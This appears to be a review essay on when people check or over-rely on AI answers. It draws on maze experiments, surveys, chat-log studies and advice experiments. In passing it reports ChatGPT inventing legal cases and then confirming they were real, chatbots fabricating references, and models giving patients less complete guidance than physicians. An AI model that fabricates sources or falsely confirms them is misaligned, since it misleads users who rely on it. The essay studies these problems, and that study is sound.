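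| What the researchers varied | People | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Maze size, and whether people saw a highlighted route | 340 | Without the route, over-reliance was higher on 25×25 mazes than on 10×10 ones. The route made no clear difference on either, but reduced over-reliance on 50×50 mazes |
| Route highlighted, or written out as "left, up, right…" | 340 | More over-reliance with the written route on medium and large mazes |
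| How conspicuous the AI's errors were | 286 | No over-reliance among 15 people whose route turned blue after crossing a wall |
| Bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents per correct maze | 114 | Less over-reliance with the larger bonus |
| How much pay people would give up to see the route | 76 | About 19 credits (just under 2 cents) more for a highlighted route than a written one |

The bonus study is the best evidence that people were making a choice, because only the reward changed while the AI and the maze difficulty stayed the same. On the largest mazes, people also chose the right exit more often when they saw the route, which suggests that they were not just rejecting more of the AI's suggestions, whether right or wrong.

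The evidence that explanations help more on harder tasks is weaker. Vasconcelos and colleagues predicted that the route would also help on medium mazes, but it did not clearly do so. On the scale of their statistical model, where zero means no effect, the estimated reduction was 0.92 for medium mazes (95% credible interval −0.31 to 2.08) and 1.74 for large ones (0.89 to 2.76). The ranges overlap enough that the true effects could be similar. The mazes were also a low-stakes game, and the explanations always revealed the AI's mistakes, whereas a chatbot's explanations often fail to do so.

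*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues more generally that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they help people verify the answer. A proposed route through a maze, for example, is easy to check even when the maze is hard to solve. The paper contrasts two cases in which an AI highlights text to explain its answer. If the question is where Einstein was born and the AI highlights "Ulm" in a trusted biography, the reader can confirm the answer at a glance. If the AI calls a film review positive and highlights its praise for the special effects, the reader still doesn't know whether the rest of the review is negative.

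Fok and Weld list 29 published comparisons of people and AI working together with each working alone. Together they did better than either alone in all five cases where the explanation made verification possible, but not in 21 of the other 24. In the remaining three, the combination did better, but people did just as well with only the AI's answer and confidence score, so the improvement can't clearly be credited to the explanation. The pattern is striking, but only five cases allowed verification. Fok and Weld also decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were public, so hindsight may have influenced their choices.

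Even a good explanation may let people confirm a right answer but not rule out a wrong one. If the AI's route to a maze exit passes through a wall, its reason is bad, but another route may still reach that exit. A valid route to one exit would hardly help someone decide which of three is nearest, and Fok and Weld expect that people would need to see the shortest route to each. No explanation could verify a forecast such as whether a defendant will reoffend, because the outcome depends partly on things that neither the user nor the AI can know.

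### A simple rule for checking

A small calculation shows how these quantities interact. It is an illustration, not a finding about how people behave. Let *p* be the user's estimate of the chance that the answer is wrong, *d* the chance that a check would find the error, *L* the loss avoided by finding it and *c* the cost of the check. A user who relies on the answer unchecked expects to lose *p* × *L*. One who checks it pays *c* and still expects to lose *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L* to errors that the check misses. Checking is the better option when

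$$p \times d \times L > c$$

Suppose that an undetected error would cost an hour:

| Believed chance of error (*p*) | Detection rate (*d*) | Longest check worth making |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.8 | 2.4 minutes |
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.6 minutes |
| 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.48 minutes |

High stakes can make an answer worth checking even when it is probably right. If the applicant values a lost year at 2,000 working hours and thinks there is only a 1% chance that the date is wrong, a check that finds 80% of errors is still worth up to 16 hours of her time, so she should make the phone call.

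Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, analyse a fuller version in which a worker who finds an error has to redo the task and may fail, which makes finding errors less valuable. In their model, workers who are poor at spotting errors and slow at the task do best to hand it to the AI without checking. Small differences in ability can move a worker from one way of working to another, for instance from doing everything by hand to delegating and checking.

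The paper illustrates the model with a clinician who read 38 medical cases with and without an AI's help. The model implies that the clinician spent about 107 seconds per case on checking and detected only 9% of the AI's errors. The AI was wrong in 63% of cases, counting an answer as wrong unless all 14 findings matched the experts'. By the simple rule, the checking was therefore worthwhile only if finding an error was worth more than about half an hour of the clinician's time, as it surely is for a missed diagnosis. But the 9% is very uncertain because it rests on a difference of one case between the AI alone, which got 14 of the 38 right, and the clinician with the AI, who got 15. The clinician working alone got 17 right.

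### Novices and better models

Novices gain least from checking because they take longer (higher *c*) and find fewer errors (lower *d*). *Caveat Lector* (2024) argues that people without legal training could benefit most from a chatbot's legal advice but face the highest risks because they cannot assess it. The AI's answer can also distort the check. *The Institutional Window* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which the share of correct ratings by inexperienced readers fell from 79.7% to 19.8% when AI suggestions were misleading. A novice may therefore be right to skip the check, but that gives her no reason to believe the answer. She may do better to ask someone who can judge it.

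Better models reduce the value of each check, and this can cancel out some of the improvement. Imagine a user with accurate beliefs who can make a one-minute check that finds 80% of errors, each of which would cost her an hour:

| Share of answers that are wrong | Value of a check | Does she check? | Errors that get through | Her expected cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4 minutes | Yes | 1% of answers | 1.6 minutes |
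| 2% | 0.96 minutes | No | 2% of answers | 1.2 minutes |
| 1% | 0.48 minutes | No | 1% of answers | 0.6 minutes |

When the error rate falls from 5% to 2%, the user stops checking and twice as many errors get through. She is still better off because she saves the minute that checking took, but a colleague who has to work with her answers is worse off. Even if the error rate falls to 1%, as many errors reach the colleague as when the rate was 5% and she checked.

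A user who overestimates an AI may end up worse off. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models a worker who decides how much effort to put into each project. In this model, a more capable AI always improves joint performance when the worker judges it accurately. But if the worker overestimates the AI, greater capability within some range makes joint performance worse, because the worker withdraws too much effort.

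Employers can't easily solve this by rewarding accuracy. By the simple rule, when 5% of answers are wrong, a worker will make a one-minute check that finds 80% of errors only if catching an error earns at least 25 minutes' pay. When 1% are wrong, the reward has to be at least 125 minutes' pay. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves more generally that if pay depends only on accuracy, the cost of keeping people checking grows without limit as AI errors become rarer.

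Rare errors are also harder to notice. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that people labelling images missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare. In one of its studies, they missed more than half of the targets when only 10% of images contained one. Spotting a target in an image differs from spotting a false sentence, but if the effect carries over, *d* falls along with *p* and the table above is too optimistic.

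### What the rule leaves out

The maze experiments support the parts of the rule about effort and reward, since people over-relied less when checking was easier or better rewarded. They give much less support to the idea that people know *p*. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites evidence that users overestimate what language models know. In a US survey by Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), about three-quarters of respondents said they check AI output at least some of the time. This suggests a general awareness that AI makes mistakes, but to decide whether to check a particular answer, a user needs to know how likely that answer is to be wrong.

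Experience may not correct a bad estimate either. Someone who believes that a chatbot is almost never wrong won't check its answers, so she won't see many of its errors and will keep her belief. Qi and Wang cite a model by De Véricourt and Gurkan in which people supervising a machine may never find out whether it is better than they are, for a similar reason. Checking a few answers at random, including ones that seem fine, would help. The simple rule undervalues these checks because it counts only the error in the answer being checked, not what the user learns about the system.

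People also tend to save thorough checks for answers that look suspicious. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* describes a study of 22 professional analysts checking AI-generated data analyses. The analysts first looked at what the tool had done, and when something looked off, they turned to whether the results made sense. This is efficient if errors do look suspicious. For example, if five of 100 answers are wrong, a user with good suspicions who checks the ten that look worst might catch four of the errors. But if wrong answers look just like right ones, those ten will include only 0.5 errors on average, the same as ten picked at random.

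Finally, the person who decides whether to check may not be the one who suffers if the answer is wrong. In Huang and colleagues' main numerical example, the difference between success and failure is worth 26 units to the institution and 14 to the worker. The worker will then sensibly skip some checks that the institution would want, even if nobody is biased or mistaken about the AI. Penalties can narrow the gap. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that lawyers now check AI-written documents because skipping the check could leave them worse off than doing it. Its evidence is that courts have punished lawyers and required them to certify their use of AI. This shows that lawyers have a motive to check, but not how often or how well they do it.

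### Relying on an answer without checking it

If no check could find an error, *d* is zero and checking is never worthwhile. The answer may still be unsafe to rely on, so a user who skips a check needs some other reason to believe it.

Karnatak and colleagues propose three conditions that a reasonably accurate system must meet before users have adequate grounds to rely on its output.

- **Epistemic humility** means that the system makes its limits clear, tells users what to do about them, and does not drop the warning when they ask again. By this standard, ChatGPT failed twice in *Mata v. Avianca*, when it presented the invented cases without a warning and when it confirmed that they were real.
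- **Epistemic access** means that users can inspect the basis of an answer and challenge it. Legal tools that attach real but irrelevant cases to their claims make this difficult.
- **Resistance to epistemic injustice** means that the system takes people's knowledge and needs seriously whoever they are. Karnatak and colleagues cite a test in which five models gave more complete guidance when a question came from a physician than when a patient asked about the same clinical facts. A patient who is told only to see a doctor can't tell whether the model doesn't know the answer or is withholding it.

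Karnatak and colleagues consider all three necessary, so excellent sources can't make up for false confidence. But they don't require users to check everything. The applicant could rely on a date without opening the link if the link led to the right notice and the chatbot had been open about any doubt.

The most serious objection is that a good track record seems to be enough on its own to justify relying on a tool. People rely on calculators without being able to inspect the circuits or, in many cases, do the sum themselves. In philosophy, reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, and Karnatak and colleagues acknowledge a reliabilist account of trust in AI by Ferrario. Fok and Weld's view that people should follow whichever is more likely to be right, the human or the AI, also allows people to rely on past performance. *From Process to Evidence* (2026)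 explains that the American Bar Association's Opinion 512 allows this for US lawyers too. How much a lawyer should verify depends on the tool and the task, and earlier testing can justify checking less.

The third condition is also open to an objection. A system that gives patients worse answers than it gives physicians treats the patients unfairly, but it isn't obvious why that should undermine a physician's grounds for relying on a correct answer.

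Karnatak and colleagues can reply that they are concerned with high-stakes professional work, where systems shape people's reasoning, and not with simple tools like calculators. A track record also covers only the kind of task that produced it, which is a serious limit for chatbots because their performance varies so much between tasks, and an update can make the record out of date. Users need to know when a task falls outside the record, and epistemic humility is meant to help them recognize this. Fok and Weld also point out that users who always follow the AI because of its record can never get better results than the AI would alone.

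These replies show that a track record is often unavailable, but not that it would be insufficient. For a narrow and stable task that somebody has tested well, it seems too strict to insist on all three conditions. The testing has to be substantial, though. Even if a system makes no mistakes, testers need about 300 correct answers to be 95% confident that its error rate on that kind of question is below 1%. The applicant has no such test results for deadlines, and a chatbot that mentions an "official notice" without linking to it doesn't give her access to the notice either. The university could test its chatbot on its own deadlines, repeat the test after every update and publish the results. She would then have good grounds for relying on a date she had not checked, though with a year at stake she should probably still call.

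## How do task, stakes and setting change trust?

In surveys, many people say they trust AI more for some tasks than for others and check its answers more carefully when a mistake would matter. But users' replies in chatbot conversation logs don't always match what people say in surveys.

### Which tasks students trust ChatGPT with

Bouyzourn and Birch (2025), in *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, surveyed 115 students at the University of Edinburgh and interviewed four of them. The students rated their trust in ChatGPT for 11 tasks, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("completely"), and also rated their trust in it overall:

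| Task | Mean trust | Correlation with overall trust |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising | 3.05 | −0.04 |
| Explaining | 3.02 | 0.14 |
| Coding | 3.01 | 0.09 |
| Editing | 2.94 | 0.06 |
| Gathering information | 2.86 | 0.23 |
| Writing | 2.79 | 0.16 |
| Translating | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Generating ideas | 2.73 | 0.00 |
| Problem-solving | 2.52 | 0.24 |
| Entertainment | 2.22 | 0.13 |
| Finding sources | 2.19 | 0.31 |

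Even the most trusted tasks scored about 3, the middle of the scale. Bouyzourn and Birch attribute the higher scores for coding and summarising to verifiability, since students can run code or compare a summary with the original. Tom, a computer science student they interviewed, trusted ChatGPT with debugging because "either it gets it right or I still have the bug". He did not trust it to write more than 30 or 40 lines of code.

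Verifiability doesn't explain the whole ranking. Explaining scored as high as coding, although a student who needs an explanation often can't judge it well. Finding sources scored lowest, even though anyone can search for a title in seconds. Ishaan, another interviewee, had started to trust ChatGPT for gathering information, but lost that trust when he looked up its references and found they did not exist. When users can easily check an output, they learn how good the system is at producing it, so their trust rises only if the system turns out to be good.

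Students trusted ChatGPT least for finding sources, but their trust in it for this task correlated most strongly with their overall trust. Bouyzourn and Birch interpret this as automation bias, in which students mistake confident output for accurate output. The survey can't show this, because it did not record whether students accepted false citations or ignored evidence against them. A simpler explanation is that students who trust ChatGPT even for this task probably trust it in general, much as a student who solves the hardest exam question is probably strong overall.

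The correlation is also modest, at 0.31, and accounts for about 10% of the variation in the students' rankings. With 115 students, the true value could plausibly be between about 0.14 and 0.47, so finding sources may not be more closely tied to overall trust than problem-solving or gathering information.

### Frequent use and self-reported understanding

Students who used ChatGPT more than once a week gave it an average overall trust score of 3.43, compared with 2.85 for those who used it less often. The 46 students who said they understood how language models work trusted it less (3.06) than the 69 who did not or were unsure (3.35). Both differences remained in a regression that also included familiarity with language models, which was not clearly related to trust.

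Frequent use may build trust through good experiences, or people who already trust ChatGPT may use it more. A single survey can't separate the two. The result for understanding is weaker because its p-value was 0.049, just under the usual cut-off of 0.05, and because students rated their own understanding. The survey gave no sign that technical knowledge makes people more cautious. Computer science students trusted ChatGPT slightly more on average than others did (3.29 against 3.11), though this difference could easily be due to chance.

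The sample limits how widely these results apply. Bouyzourn and Birch recruited volunteers at one university through channels such as course announcements and social media, and 77 of the 115 studied computer science. The low ratings for finding sources may also be out of date, because chatbots that search the web can now link to real pages.

Kelley and colleagues, from Google and the Ad Council Research Institute, found a similar link between use and trust in a larger survey of 1,503 US adults in May 2025. The sample matched the population on age, gender, ethnicity, region and income. Compared with non-users, people who used generative AI only for personal tasks had 2.3 times the odds of reporting high trust in its results, after adjusting for attitudes such as excitement and concern. But users and non-users were about equally likely to say it often makes mistakes. So users can trust AI more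 without thinking it makes fewer errors, perhaps because they find it useful anyway or expect to spot the errors that matter.

### Why people check, and why they don't

Kelley and colleagues also asked people in an open question whether they check AI results, and if so, why and how. They received 951 answers and set aside 61 as irrelevant. The total was close to the number of respondents who used generative AI, so the results describe users better than they describe the general public.

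Of the remaining 890 people, 669 (75%) said they check at least sometimes, including 117 (13%) who said they always do. Another 216 (24%) said they check rarely or not at all. People may overstate how much they check, however, and they mean very different things by it. Some look up facts, while others reread the text for tone or grammar. Only 226 people (25%) described comparing the results with other sources, mostly search engines and websites. The actual number may be higher, since nobody had to describe a method.

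Many people said they checked because they knew AI makes mistakes, and some had caught it making them. Others mentioned company rules, clients or the embarrassment of passing on something false. Ninety-nine people (11%) said they checked when an answer looked suspicious or contradicted what they already knew, which helps only if errors look wrong.

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, asked similar questions of 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Participants described 936 tasks they had done with it and said whether they had thought critically about each one. Their explanations for not doing so overlap with the reasons for not checking in the US survey:

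| Reason | US public (Kelley and colleagues) | Workers who mentioned it, out of 319 (Lee and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is probably right | Trust from experience, or because AI draws on the web | 83 |
| A mistake would hardly matter | Using AI for entertainment or unimportant tasks | 55 called the task trivial |
| Checking takes too long | An extra step that defeats the purpose of AI | 44 |
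| The user can't judge the answer | | 58 |
| Checking isn't the user's job | | 11 |

The first four reasons correspond to the quantities in the simple rule for checking: the chance of an error, the loss it would cause, the effort of a check and the chance that a check would find the error. This suggests that the rule describes how people think about checking, at least when asked to explain themselves. Their estimates may still be inaccurate. One respondent to the US survey trusted AI "because it has access to the entire internet", which is a poor guide to how often its answers are wrong.

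The last reason depends on the workplace. One participant in Lee and colleagues' survey wrote marketing campaigns with ChatGPT and left verification to another part of the team. A sales representative who risked losing the job by missing a daily quota had little time to think about the output. Either of them might check more carefully at home, without a quota or a colleague to catch mistakes. They might also check less, since mistakes there could matter less. Kelley and colleagues' results don't show which is more common. People who used AI only for personal tasks had the highest estimated odds of trusting it, but the estimate for those who also used it at work was not clearly lower, and only 49 respondents used it just for work.

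### Confidence in AI for a particular task

Lee and colleagues also tested how workers' confidence related to their reported critical thinking. For each task, workers rated their confidence in the AI's ability to do it, in their own ability to do it without AI, and in their ability to evaluate the AI's output. Each extra point of confidence in the AI, on a five-point scale, was associated with half the odds of reporting critical thinking. Halving the odds would lower a rate of 60% of tasks to about 43%. Workers with more confidence in their own ability, or in their ability to evaluate the output, reported critical thinking more often.

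General trust in generative AI was not associated with critical thinking once the statistical model included confidence in the AI for the specific task. This fits Lee and See's idea of functional specificity, since a worker may trust AI in general and still scrutinise a legal letter it wrote. A questionnaire about trust in AI as a whole would miss this difference.

Lee and colleagues also found that the type of task made no clear difference, whether people used AI to create something, find or work with information, or get advice. This result seems to conflict with the Edinburgh survey, but the categories were broad, with "information" covering both looking up a fact and analysing data. The statistical model also held confidence constant. If people think less critically about some tasks because they are more confident in the AI's ability to do them, controlling for confidence would remove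 much of that effect from the estimate for task type.

The study has two further limits. Participants reported critical thinking in 555 of the 936 examples (59%), but the study counted planning a request and rewording the result as critical thinking, as well as verification. In their explanations, 114 of the 319 workers described checking output against external sources, and 23 described checking the sources the AI cited. Lee and colleagues also did not assess whether the output was right, so they can't say whether less critical thinking did any harm. For example, someone who is confident in AI for spelling and gives its corrections little thought may be right to be confident.

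### How many people use answers unchecked?

In a global study reported by *Telangana Today*, an Indian newspaper, 66% of workers relied on AI output without verifying it. The newspaper links this to a rise in low-quality work.

Euronews (2025) reported that 56% of workers in a KPMG and University of Melbourne survey said they had made mistakes at work because they used AI without checking the facts. The two reports may describe the same survey, so they shouldn't count as independent evidence.

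A newer US survey gives a lower figure. Resume Now, which offers an AI résumé builder, surveyed over 1,000 employed adults. *More Than a Third of Workers Say They Rarely Check AI Output* (Trade and Industry Development, 2026) reports that 35% said they rarely or only occasionally review AI output before using it. But on Resume Now's own page, only 40% of workers said they had used AI tools for work. The 35% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which group it describes. If it refers to all workers, it could include almost everyone who had used AI, but if it refers only to those who had used it, it amounts to about 14% of workers.

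These results are compatible with Kelley and colleagues' finding that 75% of respondents said they check at least sometimes, because someone who checks most answers may still have used an unchecked one last week. If 75% of a group sometimes check and 66% sometimes don't, at least 41% do both. Whether the public appears careful or careless in a survey depends largely on how the question is worded.

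### What users do in conversation logs

Biswas and Lin counted replies rather than people. Users questioned or disputed the answer in 28.7% of the 368,644 exchanges that contained a checkable claim or recommendation and a reply that engaged with it. The rate was 30.3% in ShareChat, a collection of conversations that people had shared publicly, and 25.2% in WildChat, whose users had agreed to let researchers collect their chats in return for free access to ChatGPT.

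This average hides large differences between conversations. Biswas and Lin took the 18,847 conversations with at least five relevant exchanges and picked out the 10% in which users questioned or disputed the largest share of answers (about 71% or more). These made up 14.0% of conversations that began with a request for technical help and 12.4% of those that began with a search for information, but only 5.2% of those that began with a writing task. Biswas and Lin did not adjust these shares for other differences, such as which chatbot people were using.

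Coding was among the tasks that the Edinburgh students trusted most, which may seem at odds with the result for technical help, but easy checking could explain both. A programmer can run the chatbot's code and come back with an error message. The logs would then show a dispute even if she had trusted the chatbot enough to try its code. A false sentence that the chatbot adds to a piece of writing triggers no error message. This explanation is a guess, because the logs don't show what users did between messages.

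The kind of conversation also predicted users' reactions slightly better than the features of the answer did. On a measure where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, predictions based on the opening topic, the type of request and the position in the conversation scored 0.592, while those based on answer features such as links, hedges and refusals scored 0.551. Both scores are low, so whether someone questions an answer depends mostly on other factors.

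Users were also more likely to question an answer if it contained a web address. This doesn't mean that links cause doubt, because a link gives people something to examine, and chatbots may supply links more often to users who have already asked for evidence.

Most answers gave users little to examine. Of the checkable answers, 31.9% invoked research, experts, reports or some other authority, while 1.33% included an explicit web address. Answers that invoked an authority were hardly more likely than others to include an address. Many users, like the applicant who was told about an "official notice", therefore heard about a source they couldn't open.

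The real gap is probably smaller than the measured one. Biswas and Lin detected appeals to authority by matching phrases, and when a person reviewed about 20 of the matches, only 67% were correct. Correcting for this would reduce the 31.9% to about 21%. The saved records may also lack links that users saw on screen. Only 0.5% of the saved answers from Perplexity, a search tool that builds its answers from web sources, contained an explicit web address.

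### Why the survey and log figures don't match

The main figures so far measure different things:

| Source | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kelley and colleagues | People who say they check at least sometimes | 75% of 890 |
| Lee and colleagues | Work tasks for which people report critical thinking | 59% of 936 |
| Resume Now | Workers who say they rarely or only occasionally review output | 35% |
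| Biswas and Lin | Replies that question or dispute a checkable answer | 28.7% of 368,644 |

The first and last rows don't show that people exaggerate how much they check, because the share of people who check can differ from the share of answers checked. Suppose 100 people each receive 20 answers, and 75 of them check just one each while the rest check none. Then 75% of people check at least sometimes, but only 75 of the 2,000 answers, or 3.75%, get checked. If those 75 people checked every answer they received, the survey result would be the same, but the share of answers checked would be 75%.

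The figures also cover different behaviour. The logs leave out checks made outside the chat but include questions such as "Are you sure?", which people might not count as checking when they fill in a survey. To find out whether people overstate their checking, researchers would have to ask people about it and record what the same people do inside and outside the chat.

A user who carries on without comment may be satisfied or may have missed a mistake. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *A paradox of AI fluency*, tried to separate these cases by having language models look for failures in about 27,000 WildChat conversations and rate how skilfully each user worked with the AI. Their main analysis, which left out two unusual groups of conversations, found failures in 24% of conversations with the least skilled users and 64% of those with the most skilled. But 85.6% of the failures with the least skilled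 users were invisible, meaning that the conversation seemed to end well despite the failure, compared with 22.1% of the failures with the most skilled.

The difference is smaller per conversation. Invisible failures affected about 21% of conversations with the least skilled users and 14% of those with the most skilled, who also set harder tasks. The comparison is partly circular, because the model rated users as more skilled when they questioned and refined answers, which also makes failures visible. Still, the results give some reason not to treat a user's silence as a sign that an answer was good.

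### Polished documents and code

A finished-looking document might discourage questions that a conversational reply would invite. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) provides some evidence from 9,830 conversations with its chatbot Claude during one week in January 2026. In 1,209 of them, Claude produced what the company calls an artifact, such as a document, a piece of code or an interactive tool. A language model recorded whether users showed certain behaviours at any point in the conversation:

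| Behaviour | Difference in conversations with artifacts (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Clarifying the goal | +14.7 |
| Specifying a format | +14.5 |
| Giving examples | +13.4 |
| Refining the work over several turns | +9.7 |
| Asking Claude to explain its reasoning | −3.1 |
| Checking facts | −3.7 |
| Identifying missing context | −5.2 |

Users gave Claude more direction when they wanted a finished product, or artifact, but they questioned the result less. Shorter or less engaged conversations don't seem to explain this. Users refined their work more often when artifacts were involved, and across the whole sample, conversations with refinement were 5.6 times as likely to include questions about Claude's reasoning. That alone would lead one to expect more questions in conversations with artifacts.

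The finding about writing tasks in Biswas and Lin's logs is consistent with Anthropic's, but their finding about technical help seems to contradict it. However, the two studies count different behaviour. Biswas and Lin count a programmer's report that the code doesn't run as disputing an answer. Anthropic counted users asking Claude to explain its reasoning or checking a fact, which a programmer reporting a failure isn't necessarily doing. She may object to every failure she sees without ever asking about hidden errors.

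Anthropic offers three explanations for the difference. An artifact's polish may make further questions seem unnecessary. People may request artifacts for tasks where facts matter less, such as designing the look of an app. Or they may evaluate artifacts elsewhere, by running the code or showing a draft to a colleague, in which case they may be checking artifacts at least as carefully as other replies. The study can't separate these explanations because users chose for themselves when to ask for an artifact. An experiment could separate them by giving people the same claims and errors in either a chat reply or a formatted report.

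### The evidence on stakes is mostly self-reported

People consistently say that stakes affect how they treat AI output. Respondents to the US survey said they checked answers that mattered for work but ignored mistakes in entertainment. Of the 319 workers Lee and colleagues studied, 116 said they had thought critically to avoid a bad outcome. One used ChatGPT to help with pharmacy training records and double-checked them because a mistake could have led to suspension. Stakes also came up in Lai and colleagues' interviews in China.

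All of this evidence is self-reported. People may remember the important occasions when they checked and forget the ones when they didn't, and few would want to admit carelessness with something important. None of these studies compared how the same people treated right and wrong answers at different stakes.

The Edinburgh survey doesn't fill this gap. Bouyzourn and Birch conclude that students trusted ChatGPT more for low-stakes tasks such as coding and summarising than for high-stakes ones such as finding references. But the students rated how much they trusted ChatGPT for each task, not how much was at stake, and faulty code can do far more damage than a faulty reference. Entertainment, surely one of the least consequential tasks, had the second-lowest trust score, which may mean only that students didn't find ChatGPT very entertaining.

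To isolate the effect of stakes, researchers would need to keep the answer the same and change only what depends on it. Some people might read that 15 March is the deadline for a degree application, and others that it is the deadline for signing up to an optional campus tour. If the first group looked up the date more often, stakes would be the cause. The researchers would also need to include correct dates, because higher stakes might just make people reject more answers, right or wrong. In the maze experiments, over-reliance fell when the bonus for a right answer was larger, but missing out on 50 cents matters much less than missing an application deadline and losing a year.

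Outside the laboratory, important questions are often difficult too, so people may want to check an answer but be unable to. Some participants in Lee and colleagues' study doubted their own ability to do a task and accepted the AI's output by default. One was using it to write legal letters, where mistakes can have serious consequences and a layperson may be unable to spot them.

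## What happens when users cannot tell that an answer is wrong?

Suppose the applicant reads the reply about 15 March closely, sees nothing wrong with it and plans around that date. There are three possible explanations. She may not know enough to spot the mistake, however hard she tries. She may be able to find it but not make the effort. Or the chatbot may have lowered her threshold for answering, which is how sure she has to be before she commits to an answer. In that case, she writes down a date she still half doubts, when without the chatbot she would have written "deadline unknown" in her calendar. Experiments that give people wrong advice can partly distinguish these explanations.

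### Giving up "I don't know"

Most experiments on over-reliance require participants to answer every question. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 participants could decline by writing "I don't know" or leaving the box blank. The six questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose details that people seldom write about online, so that a language model would probably make up an answer.

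Some participants had access to advice from the model Step 3.5 Flash, which got these questions wrong almost every time. In the first experiment they could query the model live, but it failed to respond to about 10% of requests. The later experiments therefore used 18 recorded answers, three for each question, and showed one at random. Participants had to ask for the advice in every study except Study 4, where it appeared automatically.

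Studies 2 to 4 also varied the stakes. Half of the participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. The other half had no money at stake.

| Study (participants) | Money at stake | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a (314) | No | 35.7% | 6.4% | | |
| 1b (310) | No | 43.6% | 2.6% | | |
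| 2 (812) | No | 17.3% | 1.4% | 27.6% | 10.0% |
| 2 | Yes | 21.1% | 1.8% | 33.4% | 17.3% |
| 3 (843) | No | 31.7% | 1.7% | 27.8% | 10.5% |
| 3 | Yes | 40.7% | 7.8% | 26.9% | 16.0% |
| 4 (853) | No | 34.5% | 1.2% | 27.1% | 7.2% |
| 4 | Yes | 39.3% | 7.1% | 27.1% | 14.3% |

People with AI almost stopped declining in every study. The largest drop was in Study 1b, from 44% to 3%. It made little difference whether people asked for the advice or simply saw it.

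Accuracy also fell. Across the groups with no money at stake in Studies 2 to 4, people got 27.5% of the questions right without AI and 9.2% with it. People with AI gave about two-thirds fewer right answers than similar people without it, so the AI displaced correct answers as well as filling gaps in people's knowledge. One of the 18 recorded AI answers, a green turtle, was on the list of acceptable answers, so someone who copied all the advice would have scored about 6%. The groups with AI scored 7% to 10.5%, which is not far above that.

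Only Study 2 measured confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100. With no money at stake, people without AI had an average confidence of 29.6 and got 27.6% of the questions right, so their confidence was close to their accuracy. People with AI had an average confidence of 75.9 and got 10.0% right.

### What money changed

When money was at stake, people asked for advice on fewer of the six questions, an average of 4.93 instead of 5.44 in Study 2 and 4.53 instead of 5.27 in Study 3. Those with access to AI also got 6 to 7 percentage points more questions right in all three studies. They declined about 6 points more often in Studies 3 and 4, where they were reminded of the payment at every question, but not measurably more often in Study 2, where it was explained only once.

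Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that money would make people decline more often, but that AI would weaken this effect. They found no clear sign that it did in any of the three studies. The effects of money and AI seem to have been largely independent, though the comparison is difficult because so few people with AI declined at all.

The payment also allows a check on whether people declined often enough. Someone whose answer has a probability *p* of being right expects to earn

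$$10p - 10(1 - p) = 20p - 10 \text{ cents}$$

so answering is worthwhile only if *p* is above one half. In Study 3, people with AI and money at stake answered 92% of the questions, and only about 17% of those answers were right. At these rates, the average participant would lose 36 cents over six questions, compared with 3 cents for someone without AI.

### What always-wrong advice can show

Researchers can't easily distinguish blind deference from good judgement when advice is good, because following good advice is sensible. Advice that is nearly always wrong removes this problem. The people who stopped saying "I don't know" had not learned the correct answer from the AI, because the AI didn't give it.

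Participants saw almost no good advice, so the study can't show whether people can tell good advice from bad. It also can't show whether access to AI does harm overall, because accuracy fell as a result of which questions were chosen. The same copying would have raised scores if the model had given correct answers about the films. When Marcoccia and colleagues put the questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest one but were often right on the others.

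The effect may not be specific to AI. People might have copied the same wrong answers just as readily from a web page or another person, but no group received them that way. The researchers also didn't test whether people decline as rarely when an AI is usually right. They probably would, at least at first, because participants didn't learn during the task whether the advice was right.

### Right and wrong advice on the same problems

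Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people both kinds of advice. Participants worked on seven problems from a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a wrong answer comes easily to mind. In the best-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the pair $1.20. Unlike the film questions, these problems contain everything a user needs to check an answer.

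Participants with AI could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer on some problems, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer on others, each with a short explanation. In Study 1, a laboratory experiment with 359 people, participants with AI opened the chat on just over half of the problems. When they did, they followed right advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time. People without AI solved 45.8% of the problems. Those with AI solved 71.0% when the chatbot was set to give the right answer and 31.5% when it was set to give the wrong one.

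Access to AI raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, even though about half of the AI's answers were wrong. People whose problems came with wrong advice more often were not clearly less confident.

Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", meaning the adoption of an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. The 79.8% figure overstates the AI's influence. People opened the chat on only 52.8% of the problems with wrong advice, so they followed the advice on about 42% of all such problems. The wrong advice was also the mistake that people tend to make by themselves, so some of those who "followed" it would have given the same answer anyway. The 14-percentage-point fall in accuracy is a better estimate of the damage.

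The term "surrender" is also stronger than the data support. Shaw and Nave applied it to every case in which someone followed wrong advice, but they did not observe how people reached their answers. Their count would therefore include someone who worked through the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing.

### Time pressure, rewards and feedback

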